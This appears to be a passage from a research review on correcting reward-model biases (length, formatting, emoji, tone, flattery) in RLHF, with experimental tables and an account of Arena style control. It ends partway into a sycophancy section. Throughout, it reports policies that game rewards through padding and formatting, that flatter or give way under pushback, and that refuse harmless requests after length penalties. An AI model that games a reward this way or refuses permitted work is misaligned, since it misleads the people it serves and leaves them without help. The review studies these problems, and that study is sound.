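Calibration improved the selected answers for two reward models, made them worse for two and had no clear effect on the fifth. Reward shaping improved them for four of the five. On the mathematics problems, average accuracy was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with reward shaping. Most of each change in the average came from one reward model. Calibration lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the Allen model, and reward shaping raised it by 3.6 points for the older DeBERTa model.

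Even the within-prompt correlation was a poor predictor of whether the answers improved, so a tester has to examine the selected answers themselves. Reward shaping brought the Allen model's correlation almost to zero, yet its answers lost more often than in any other case. The smallest Skywork model's answers improved slightly even though calibration gave it the strongest length bias in the table.

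The re-test is better evidence for the measurement gap than for displacement. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, flattery or any other off-target feature in the re-test, so overcorrection could explain the losses equally well. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and even a length-adjusted win rate can change just because answers get shorter. The method that did better also comes from an overlapping team, since Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers.

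Huang and colleagues had reported much better results for calibration. When they used it to label DPO training data, length-adjusted win rates were about 7 to 10 points higher than with the uncorrected reward in all four combinations of language model and reward model. However, they had chosen reward models with a strong length bias. The newer reward models in the re-test had less bias to remove within prompts, which may explain why a correction fitted to the pooled data so often overshot. Huang and colleagues also assume that longer answers are, on average, neither better nor worse, and the method can remove useful information where that is false.

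### What thirty papers measured

None of the 30 papers in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues has all the measurements needed to confirm a success. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

- **Five** have evidence that answers got worse in at least one setting.
- **Twelve** report better answers but lack the necessary measurements of off-target features.
- **Thirteen** leave open whether the correction itself made answers better or worse. Some of them never trained a policy, and others did not separate the correction's effect from other changes.

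The five with evidence of harm all concern length. Two are included because of the best-of-64 re-test, and one of these is the reward-shaping method that helped four out of five reward models. Another two involve the same technique, balancing the training data by length, which Singhal and colleagues tried and Bu and colleagues later repeated as a baseline for their own method. The last is a length penalty for DPO by Park and colleagues, who described the fall in win rate as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimated that it was significant.

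Three of the twelve papers with better answers tracked something about the policy's outputs besides quality. All three recorded length, and one also recorded refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the policy's answers sounded, although Lamparth and colleagues expect length penalties to affect confidence in particular.

Lamparth and colleagues label the twelve papers "not certified", which is a judgement about the evidence and does not mean that the methods failed. A drug trial that recorded recoveries but no side effects would deserve the same label, even if the drug were safe. The twelve papers also had no such standard to follow, since it was introduced alongside the survey. Their methods may have removed the target bias and changed nothing else. Even if some of them displaced it, the answers may still have improved overall. The survey therefore can't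 be used to estimate how often corrections displace a bias.

### How to check a correction

An audit test is still a sensible first filter, because it is cheap and catches corrections that miss even their target. For a correction that passes, the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues amount to roughly the following procedure:

1. **List the off-target features in advance.** The list should include at least length, confidence and flattery, apart from whichever one the correction targets. Formatting, hedging and refusals are useful additions.
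2. **Produce matched answers under both rewards.** Best-of-N is the cheapest way, since one pool of 64 answers per prompt serves both. A short training run can be a stronger test, because best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the reference model.
3. **Measure quality independently.** Use known correct answers where they exist. If an AI judge has the same scoring instructions as the reward model, it may reward the same exploits.
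4. **Compare the spread of the reward scores.** If the correction has changed the spread, it has also changed the effective strength of β. Rescaling the corrected reward to its old spread and repeating the comparison shows how much of any change in confidence or flattery came from that.
5. **Change the starting conditions.** Repeat the test with a reference model from a different family. Then refit the correction on a second audit set, for example one with human labels if the first had AI labels, and see whether the outcome changes.
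6. **If quality fell, try weaker versions of the correction.** This separates a correction that was merely too strong from one that removed useful information.

If answers become more accurate but also more overconfident, a developer might reasonably keep the correction and correct the overconfidence next. It is worth first reading some of the paired answers side by side, or running an automated search for differences between the two sets, in case the correction also changed something nobody had listed.

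## What followed corrections for length

Developers have corrected for length more often than for any other rater exploit, so the effects of these corrections are the best documented. There are more documented cases of overcorrection than clear cases of a new exploit, although few researchers looked for new exploits.

### How much of the reward was length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT used people's judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack ranked answers by upvotes on technical forums. RLCD paired a reply that a language model generated to be good with one it generated to be bad. The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a similar length, compared with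 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained answers were so much longer that few fell in the same length band as the original ones. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, simulated annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better.

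The annotators' choices depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding such as repetition, so the policy could reach the target only by describing things more fully. If they are right, some of the added length was useful detail, which a correction for length can remove.

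### Four kinds of correction

**Balanced data** removes the raters' bias toward longer answers before the reward model learns it. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. The results differed sharply between datasets. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which simulated annotators preferred the corrected policy to the uncorrected one.

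| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Average answer, tokens | Corrected policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | Training failed | – |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 | 44% |

On WebGPT, the reward model trained on length-balanced data was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, its scores still tracked length almost as closely as before. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length. A reward model may therefore learn the bias from a small number of easy examples even when the dataset as a whole is balanced.

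A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a version, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, annotators preferred the policy trained with the penalty only 44% of the time. Park and colleagues built a penalty into DPO in 2024. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this penalty lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to about 45% at one value of β. It also left much of the bias in place. Length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the implicit reward on policy outputs in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

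Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from quality in *ODIN* by giving a reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and fitting their sum to the raters' choices. Extra terms in the training objective push the correlation between r_Q and length towards zero and the correlation between r_L and length towards one. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

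The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still chose the longer answer in about 73% of those comparisons, based on its accuracy when the raters preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one. The uncorrected model chose the longer answer in about 78%, and the raters did so in 66%. The correction therefore seems to have removed a little under half of the model's excess preference for longer answers relative to the raters, rather than all of it, as the correlation alone would suggest.

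**Length-controlled win rates** correct the evaluation instead of the reward. The method fits a statistical model to an AI judge's choices, with the difference in length as a predictor, and estimates how often each system would win if the answers were equally long. The adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues changed only the length they asked one model to write, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

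### A length penalty with a control group

The clearest evidence of what else a length correction changes comes from the matched runs by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward was

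r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from a public dataset, UltraFeedback.

The researchers then tested the policies on new prompts. They measured knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy had to state the probability that its answer was right. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. *Discrimination* is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Brackets show 95% intervals.

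| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
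| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 [0.52, 0.64] | 0.65 [0.59, 0.70] | 0.60 [0.54, 0.66] |

The strongest penalty made the policy less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. The sycophancy test in the last row shows no reliable change. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy, confidence and calibration all stayed close to their original levels.

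Two details affect how far the result applies to ordinary length corrections. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped training answers at 256 tokens, so there was little excess length to correct. The penalty of 4 roughly cancelled that growth. Only the penalty of 8, which pushed answers well below their original length, caused statistically clear harm. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty of 4 had the same effect, but too weakly to confirm with four seeds. This is plausible because all three trivia and confidence averages moved in the same direction.

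The rise in calibration error also makes the change in confidence look larger than it was. The gap between average confidence and trivia accuracy widened by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43. Falling accuracy contributed 0.15 of that increase, and rising confidence contributed 0.04. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong without lowering its stated confidence.

### Did shorter answers simply cost accuracy?

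Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to displacement because a length penalty favours leaving out the hedges that already lower reward model scores. A rival explanation is that shorter answers are less accurate because they leave less room for working and detail.

The simplest form of the rival explanation, a lack of room, doesn't fit the trivia test. That test asks only for a best guess and a probability, so its answers are a few words long under every penalty. A lack of room also doesn't explain why stated confidence rose.

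A broader explanation is harder to rule out, namely that the policy may have learned brevity at the expense of other things, with higher confidence as a side effect. At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points, which could outweigh a real difference in quality. Standard GRPO also divides the scores in each group by their spread, so a large length penalty shrinks the influence of the rest of the reward. The steady MMLU score is evidence against general damage, but it does not rule out damage to recall, because choosing the right option from a list is easier than recalling an answer unprompted.

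Refusals could also explain part of the fall. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often. They think this is unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with a known correct one. But such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong, so more refusals would lower the measured accuracy. Counting refusals among the trivia answers would show whether this happened.

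The four runs at λ = 8 must also have differed widely, because the reported interval runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and sampling error alone, with 1,000 questions, would give only about 0.03 on either side of the average. If the runs that lost the most accuracy also gained the most confidence, the two changes would be more likely to share a cause.

The most direct test of displacement would check whether the reward model scores more confident answers higher when the prompt and length are the same. Lamparth and colleagues expect that it does but have not run this test on the policy's answers. They measured confidence as a number attached to trivia answers, while training rewarded answers to general requests. Nobody has shown that the penalised policies sounded more assertive in ordinary answers.

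The run therefore shows that a strong length penalty can raise confidence and lower accuracy at the same time. It is weaker evidence that confidence rose because the reward model scored confident answers higher. The result also comes from one small policy, one set of prompts and one reward model, and a single AI judge graded the trivia answers.

### Refusals after a length penalty

Miao and colleagues reported a different aftereffect in 2025. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Miao's team applied a fixed length penalty during PPO training of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPT-4-judged win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals.

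Correcting for length could lead a model to exploit refusals instead. A refusal takes a sentence or two, while a helpful answer may take several paragraphs, so a per-token penalty favours the refusal even if the reward model scores both equally. A related failure occurred with patterning, a 2026 method that reweights the comparisons used to train a reward model. It gave less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The retrained reward model's accuracy on one set of safety questions then fell by 44 points, which Lamparth and colleagues interpret as a shift towards short refusals of harmless requests.

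Neither case establishes that correcting for length led a policy to a new exploit. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often the penalised and unpenalised policies refused. The unpenalised policy might have refused just as often, in which case the penalty only made an existing tendency visible. The patterning experiment did not train a policy.

Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did make the comparison for CROME, a broader correction that targets several superficial features at once. At every N, best-of-N selection with CROME led to refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with the uncorrected reward model. The direction is consistent with the other two cases, but the effect is small, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the results lack uncertainty estimates.

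### Corrections that went too far

Some developers of reward models now curate their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test whether this had worked. For each problem they produced a concise correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A model that rewards correctness should score the concise and padded versions above the incorrect one equally often.

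| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Padded correct answer preferred | Padded correct answer preferred, after reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model had the familiar bias towards length and could not otherwise tell correct answers from wrong ones. Once reward shaping had removed that bias, its accuracy on padded answers fell to chance. The four newer models were biased against length. Padding a correct solution made them 7 to 25 points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. Readers may dislike padding, but few would choose a wrong answer over a padded correct one.

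Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the developers curated the data. That inference is reasonable, but they had no otherwise identical reward models trained without the curation for comparison. The reversal also depends on the kind of text. On RewardBench2, a broad collection of prompts, the Allen and Skywork Llama models still gave longer answers higher scores overall, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27. A developer who corrects further for length because of this overall result could make the mathematics result worse.

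Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, examined how two length corrections affected both the reward model and the policy. They trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons, one with balanced data and another with the *ODIN* design, then trained policies with PPO. Both corrections nearly removed the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with balanced data and to 57.9% with *ODIN*.

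Bu and colleagues argue that both methods suppress length even where the question calls for a fuller answer. On comparisons they class as length-sensitive, the reward model's error rate rose from 19% to 44% with balanced data and 45% with *ODIN*. This evidence is weaker than it looks. They sorted the comparisons by whether the preferred answer was longer, so any reward model that stops favouring length will do worse on that group. The policies provide a better test:

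| Reward used in training | Average answer, tokens | Wins against uncorrected policy | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Uncorrected | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| *ODIN* design | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive correction | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The balanced-data policy wrote answers well below the starting length and clearly lost. The *ODIN* policy was close to even overall, losing 40% to 26% where longer answers had been preferred and winning 30% to 22% elsewhere. A correction that ignores how long an answer each question needs would produce this pattern. But GPT-4o judged these comparisons without an adjustment for length, so some of the balanced-data policy's losses may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

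The adaptive correction, which Bu and colleagues propose, keeps the separate length score and multiplies it by a weight predicted from the prompt, so length can still earn reward when someone asks for a detailed explanation. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the uncorrected one and won more often than it lost on both groups of questions. This was a single run, and they did not measure confidence, flattery or refusals.

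### Corrections that improved the answers

Several other corrections produced shorter and better answers. In 2023, Shen and colleagues used a small extra model to absorb the length bias during reward training, then discarded that model. Lamparth and colleagues report that human judges preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and that its answers were shorter in all six configurations tested.

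Chen and colleagues compared policies at matched lengths so that a judge's preference for longer answers could not decide the result. At average lengths above about 210 tokens, the *ODIN* policies beat policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even those with a length penalty or a cap on the reward. Eight college students preferred the *ODIN* answers at each of the three lengths they compared. The *ODIN* policies also kept their scores on four standard tests, including MMLU. However, those scores may not reveal a loss of factual recall, because none of the four tests measures open-ended recall of facts, and MMLU accuracy held steady in the GRPO run while trivia accuracy collapsed.

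Work from 2026, as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, includes some larger gains:

- **Zhao and colleagues** fitted a curve to the relationship between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. Length-controlled win rates rose in all seven settings they report, with shorter answers in each.
- **Kim and colleagues** added edited pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%, again with shorter answers.
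- **Srivastava and colleagues** raised it from 52% to 60% with CROME, while answers became about 4% shorter.

The 18-point gain is three times the shift that Yuan and colleagues got by changing length alone, so the new length is unlikely to explain it. Length could more easily explain the CROME gain of about 8 points, although a length change of only 4% would probably not move the win rate far. These experiments mostly rely on one starting model and report no uncertainty, so they show that a length correction can improve answers but not how reliably it does.

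Results for the same method also vary between teams. Kim and colleagues found that an *ODIN* policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, against 19% for an uncorrected policy. The model they started from had 17%, so the *ODIN* training may have failed.

### Sorting the cases

| Correction | What else changed | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty under GRPO | Trivia accuracy fell and confidence rose slightly | Overcorrection with some displacement |
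| Penalty under PPO (Miao) | Refusals appeared | Displacement or unmasking |
| Curated reward-model data | Padded correct answers lost to wrong ones more often | Overcorrection of the reward model |
| Balanced data on WebGPT (Bu) | The policy lost more comparisons | Overcorrection, with displacement untested |
| Adaptive and 2026 corrections | Answers improved | Success, with displacement mostly untested |

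Lamparth and colleagues classify the GRPO run as harmful displacement rather than overcorrection, although the penalty pushed answers below their original length and most of the harm was lost accuracy. A developer who saw only the label might try to correct confidence next, when weakening the length penalty would be the better first step.

No length experiment demonstrates unmasking, because researchers rarely measure a second exploit before the correction. They rarely measure one afterwards either, but Lamparth and colleagues checked confidence in the GRPO run and found an increase.

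Whether answers stay above their original length does not reliably predict whether a correction does harm. The GRPO penalty and Bu and colleagues' balanced data both cut answers below that length and did harm. But on Stack, balanced data cut answers from a starting length of 203 tokens to 148, and annotators preferred them to the uncorrected policy's answers. On RLCD, balanced data left answers longer than the starting model's, and they still lost. More than half of the original gain in reward on Stack had come from something other than length, so the policy could still learn something useful from the corrected reward.

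## What followed corrections for lists, bold text and emoji

Lists, headings, bold text and emoji can also make an answer look more thorough or friendly, and a policy can add them without improving the content. Researchers have measured graders' preference for formatting in some detail. But the best-known correction adjusts a public leaderboard, not the training reward, so there is less evidence about what a policy does when its reward is corrected for formatting than when it is corrected for length.

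### Which formats win

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that had a particular feature and made a copy of each without it. Seven graders then compared 200 of these pairs for each feature. The table shows how often five of the graders chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A grader with no preference would score about 50%.

| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Eager opening ("Sure, ...") |
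|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

All five raters favoured bold text, but their preferences differed on almost everything else. Training a policy against Skywork Critic would encourage it to use emoji, while training it against FsfairX would discourage it from using them. Some of these preferences may be justified, since deleting a link can remove a useful source and deleting list markers can make steps harder to follow.

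The evidence on people is weaker because Zhang and colleagues did not show the edited pairs to people. Instead, they counted features of the answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Winners also more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an eager tone. People did not share GPT-4's preference for emoji and links. These counts cannot show whether people liked the bold text itself or preferred the models that use it for other reasons.

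Formatting can also reverse a judgement about content. Two models gave the same correct figure for the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous answer. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the weaker answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred the weaker answer instead.

### From a hundred examples to a habit

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data would create such a preference. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a training set, which left 71,600 comparisons, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. A reward model trained on the cleaned data alone scored the list version higher 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or about 100 comparisons, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

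The bias was easy to learn in this setting because the cleaned data had no lists, so nothing contradicted the added pairs, and the two answers in each pair differed only in format. A hundred biased comparisons would probably matter less in ordinary data, where both good and bad answers contain lists.

A reward model trained with both kinds of biased pair chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. When trained with only one kind, at the same dose, reward models chose bold text 88% of the time and lists 79.5% of the time. Differences this small could be chance with 200 test pairs, so the two biases seem to have barely affected each other. This is some evidence that removing one format preference does not automatically strengthen another in the reward model.

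Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B, then used DPO to train on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained on cleaned data. They also report that best-of-N selection exploits the reward models' biases toward these formats.

Repeated rounds had a larger effect. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers in each round and the reward model scores them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as a policy trained in a single pass on 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. PPO also produced more formatting than the single pass. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploring as it trains. Their iterative runs also reset the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty never applied to the policy's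 total distance from its starting point, which may explain part of the growth.

### Taking the preference out of the reward

Zhang and colleagues corrected the reward by adapting the *ODIN* design, with one output for quality and another for format. Format is harder to separate from quality than length is, because many answers have no special formatting. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, so a training batch might include no examples, and the estimated correlation between bold text and reward became unstable. Correcting for bold text this way lowered accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the formatted examples together and skipping the correction for batches without any restored accuracy to 98%.

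| Training of the reward model | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Accuracy, hard chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Delete all pairs with either format | 49% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs, correcting both formats | 50.5% | 53% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the preferences but cost 57% of the training data. The two-output method removed them without that loss.

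The experiment came close to testing for displacement. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models with a correction for bold text alone and others with a correction for lists alone, but they reported results only for the format each correction targeted. They also had test pairs for emoji, links and exclamation marks but did not report the corrected models' results on them. They did not train a policy on a corrected reward.

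RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It pairs a correct answer with one containing a subtle error, and presents each as short plain text, longer plain text and longer text with markdown. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, one of the best reward models of the time picked the correct answer only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

That figure comes from models that developers have since replaced. A higher score on those pairs would not by itself show that the bias is gone, because a reward model that penalizes elaborate answers would also do very well on them. Fein and colleagues found this kind of reversal for length in four newer reward models, so a tester should also check the pairs in which the *correct* answer has the more elaborate style.

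### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Its leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, with a strength s for each language model in place of a reward for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

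The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each is the difference divided by the sum, then rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 a large gap and 520 against 500 a tiny one. The fit estimates the weights γ and the strengths together from all the votes.

Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B. Without style terms, A leads by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Suppose also that A's answers are typically longer by one unit of z but otherwise have the same formatting. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so A's adjusted lead is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. B then ranks above A and would be expected to win 51% of the votes if their answers were equally long.

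The weights for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Most of what looked like a taste for lists among voters was therefore a taste for longer answers, which tend to contain more of them. The ranks also depended on which terms were in the model:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
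|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled many users. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, but also notes that Claude lost some comparisons by refusing too often. Correcting for style does not adjust for refusals.

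The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Because the votes are observational, the regression cannot separate the effect of length itself from the effect of the useful content that comes with it. The adjustment also applies the same weights to every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that its search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there.

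Style control changes the ranking after people have voted. A developer who trains on the same votes without a correction still rewards long answers and lists, so the policy will keep producing them. The ranking affects training only indirectly, when developers care about their place on it.

### Were emoji and enthusiasm new?

The four original terms corrected for habits that researchers already knew about. Singhal and colleagues had measured the reward for length a year earlier, and GPT-4o-mini's rank made the issue hard to ignore.

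In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added corrections for emoji count and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using an AI model to rate tone on a five-step scale. They made the addition because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. This suggests that expressiveness had grown, but they did not count emoji or enthusiastic answers over time. At least part of the habit was older, since Zhang and colleagues noticed in 2024 that Google's Gemma models used more emoji than Llama or Mistral models. Applying the new measures to the 2024 votes would show how much had changed.

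Emoji had a weight of −0.004, so voters gave them essentially no reward after adjustment for other features. This agrees with the earlier finding that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emoji. If emoji did become more common, AI judges or reward models are more likely than Arena's voters to have encouraged them. Tone is a better candidate for a rater exploit, since a very positive tone had a weight of +0.029 and a neutral one −0.026. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects which models write cheerfully.

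Length still had a weight of 0.238, close to the original 0.249. Eight months of style control had done little to change what voters liked, which is expected because the correction adjusts only the ranking.

Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but Arena's changelog for August 2025 to October 2026 lists no emoji or tone terms. In May 2026 Arena added two other terms, one for an advantage to the answer on the left and one for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Both biases appeared in votes from a new procedure that turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Because they came from this change in how Arena collects votes, they are not evidence of whether models had acquired a new habit.

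LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the current ranking code, which still fits a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for the style-controlled leaderboards. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this measures errors directly instead of estimating how far presentation swayed voters. It can therefore penalise a persuasive falsehood even if nobody has listed the stylistic feature that made it persuasive. According to Arena's *AutoEval scores*, later that month Arena began giving new models provisional scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Until enough people have voted, those scores could carry the reward model's biases about format.

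### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for an "experimental chat version". Willison (2025) pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta had released a different model. The leaderboard's operators said, in a statement Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons.

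The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggested that Meta had tuned the experimental version of Maverick to give detailed, clearly formatted answers, and reported that it fell from second to fifth with style control. It also dropped when Chen and colleagues added emoji and tone to the controls. The ordinary version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

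Length and markdown therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may have given better answers, or voters may have liked something the four terms did not measure, such as its enthusiasm, but it is impossible to tell which from the ranks. The case also isn't evidence of displacement, because nothing indicates that Meta had first corrected the model's formatting and then seen another habit become more common.

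It does show how a leaderboard can act as a reward. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* now requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. As of April 2026, the rules still let them test several unreleased variants and see the scores privately. Releasing the variant with the highest score is a form of best-of-N applied to whole models instead of answers. If a developer picks by the style-controlled score, extra length and lists no longer help a variant win, but any appealing feature that the regression doesn't control for still does.

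### Has correcting a format caused another exploit?

No controlled study has shown rater exploits returning in new forms after corrections for lists, bold text or emoji. Lamparth and colleagues include style among the biases whose correction could strengthen another bias, but their training experiment penalised length.

The nearest result comes from a correction for other features. Junsoo Park and colleagues fine-tuned the FsfairX reward model on data meant to remove several biases, including the one towards length, and called the result OffsetBias. Zhang and colleagues found that its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, which is more than chance would explain with 200 pairs. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, so its preference for formatting as a whole did not clearly increase. The comparison did not include a trained policy or a version of FsfairX with the same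 amount of extra training on uncorrected data. The preference for lists may simply have risen because the new data contained more winning answers with lists.

At a fixed β, penalising lists should also reduce headings and bold text, which usually accompany lists, and probably shorten answers. The features more likely to increase are those that can replace lists in an answer to the same prompt, such as a warmer conversational tone in flowing prose. Researchers could test this by doing matched runs with Zhang and colleagues' original and corrected rewards and comparing the answers' tone, confidence and agreement.

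## What followed corrections for flattery and agreement

Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for several behaviors that please the user. These differ enough that correcting one can leave another in place, and sometimes make it more common.

### Five habits under one name

| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | Calling a mediocre design brilliant |
| Agreeing with a false claim | Confirming that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7) |
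| Giving way under pushback | Dropping a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" |
| Accepting a flawed premise | Offering tips for becoming fearless to a longboarder who was nearly hit by a car |
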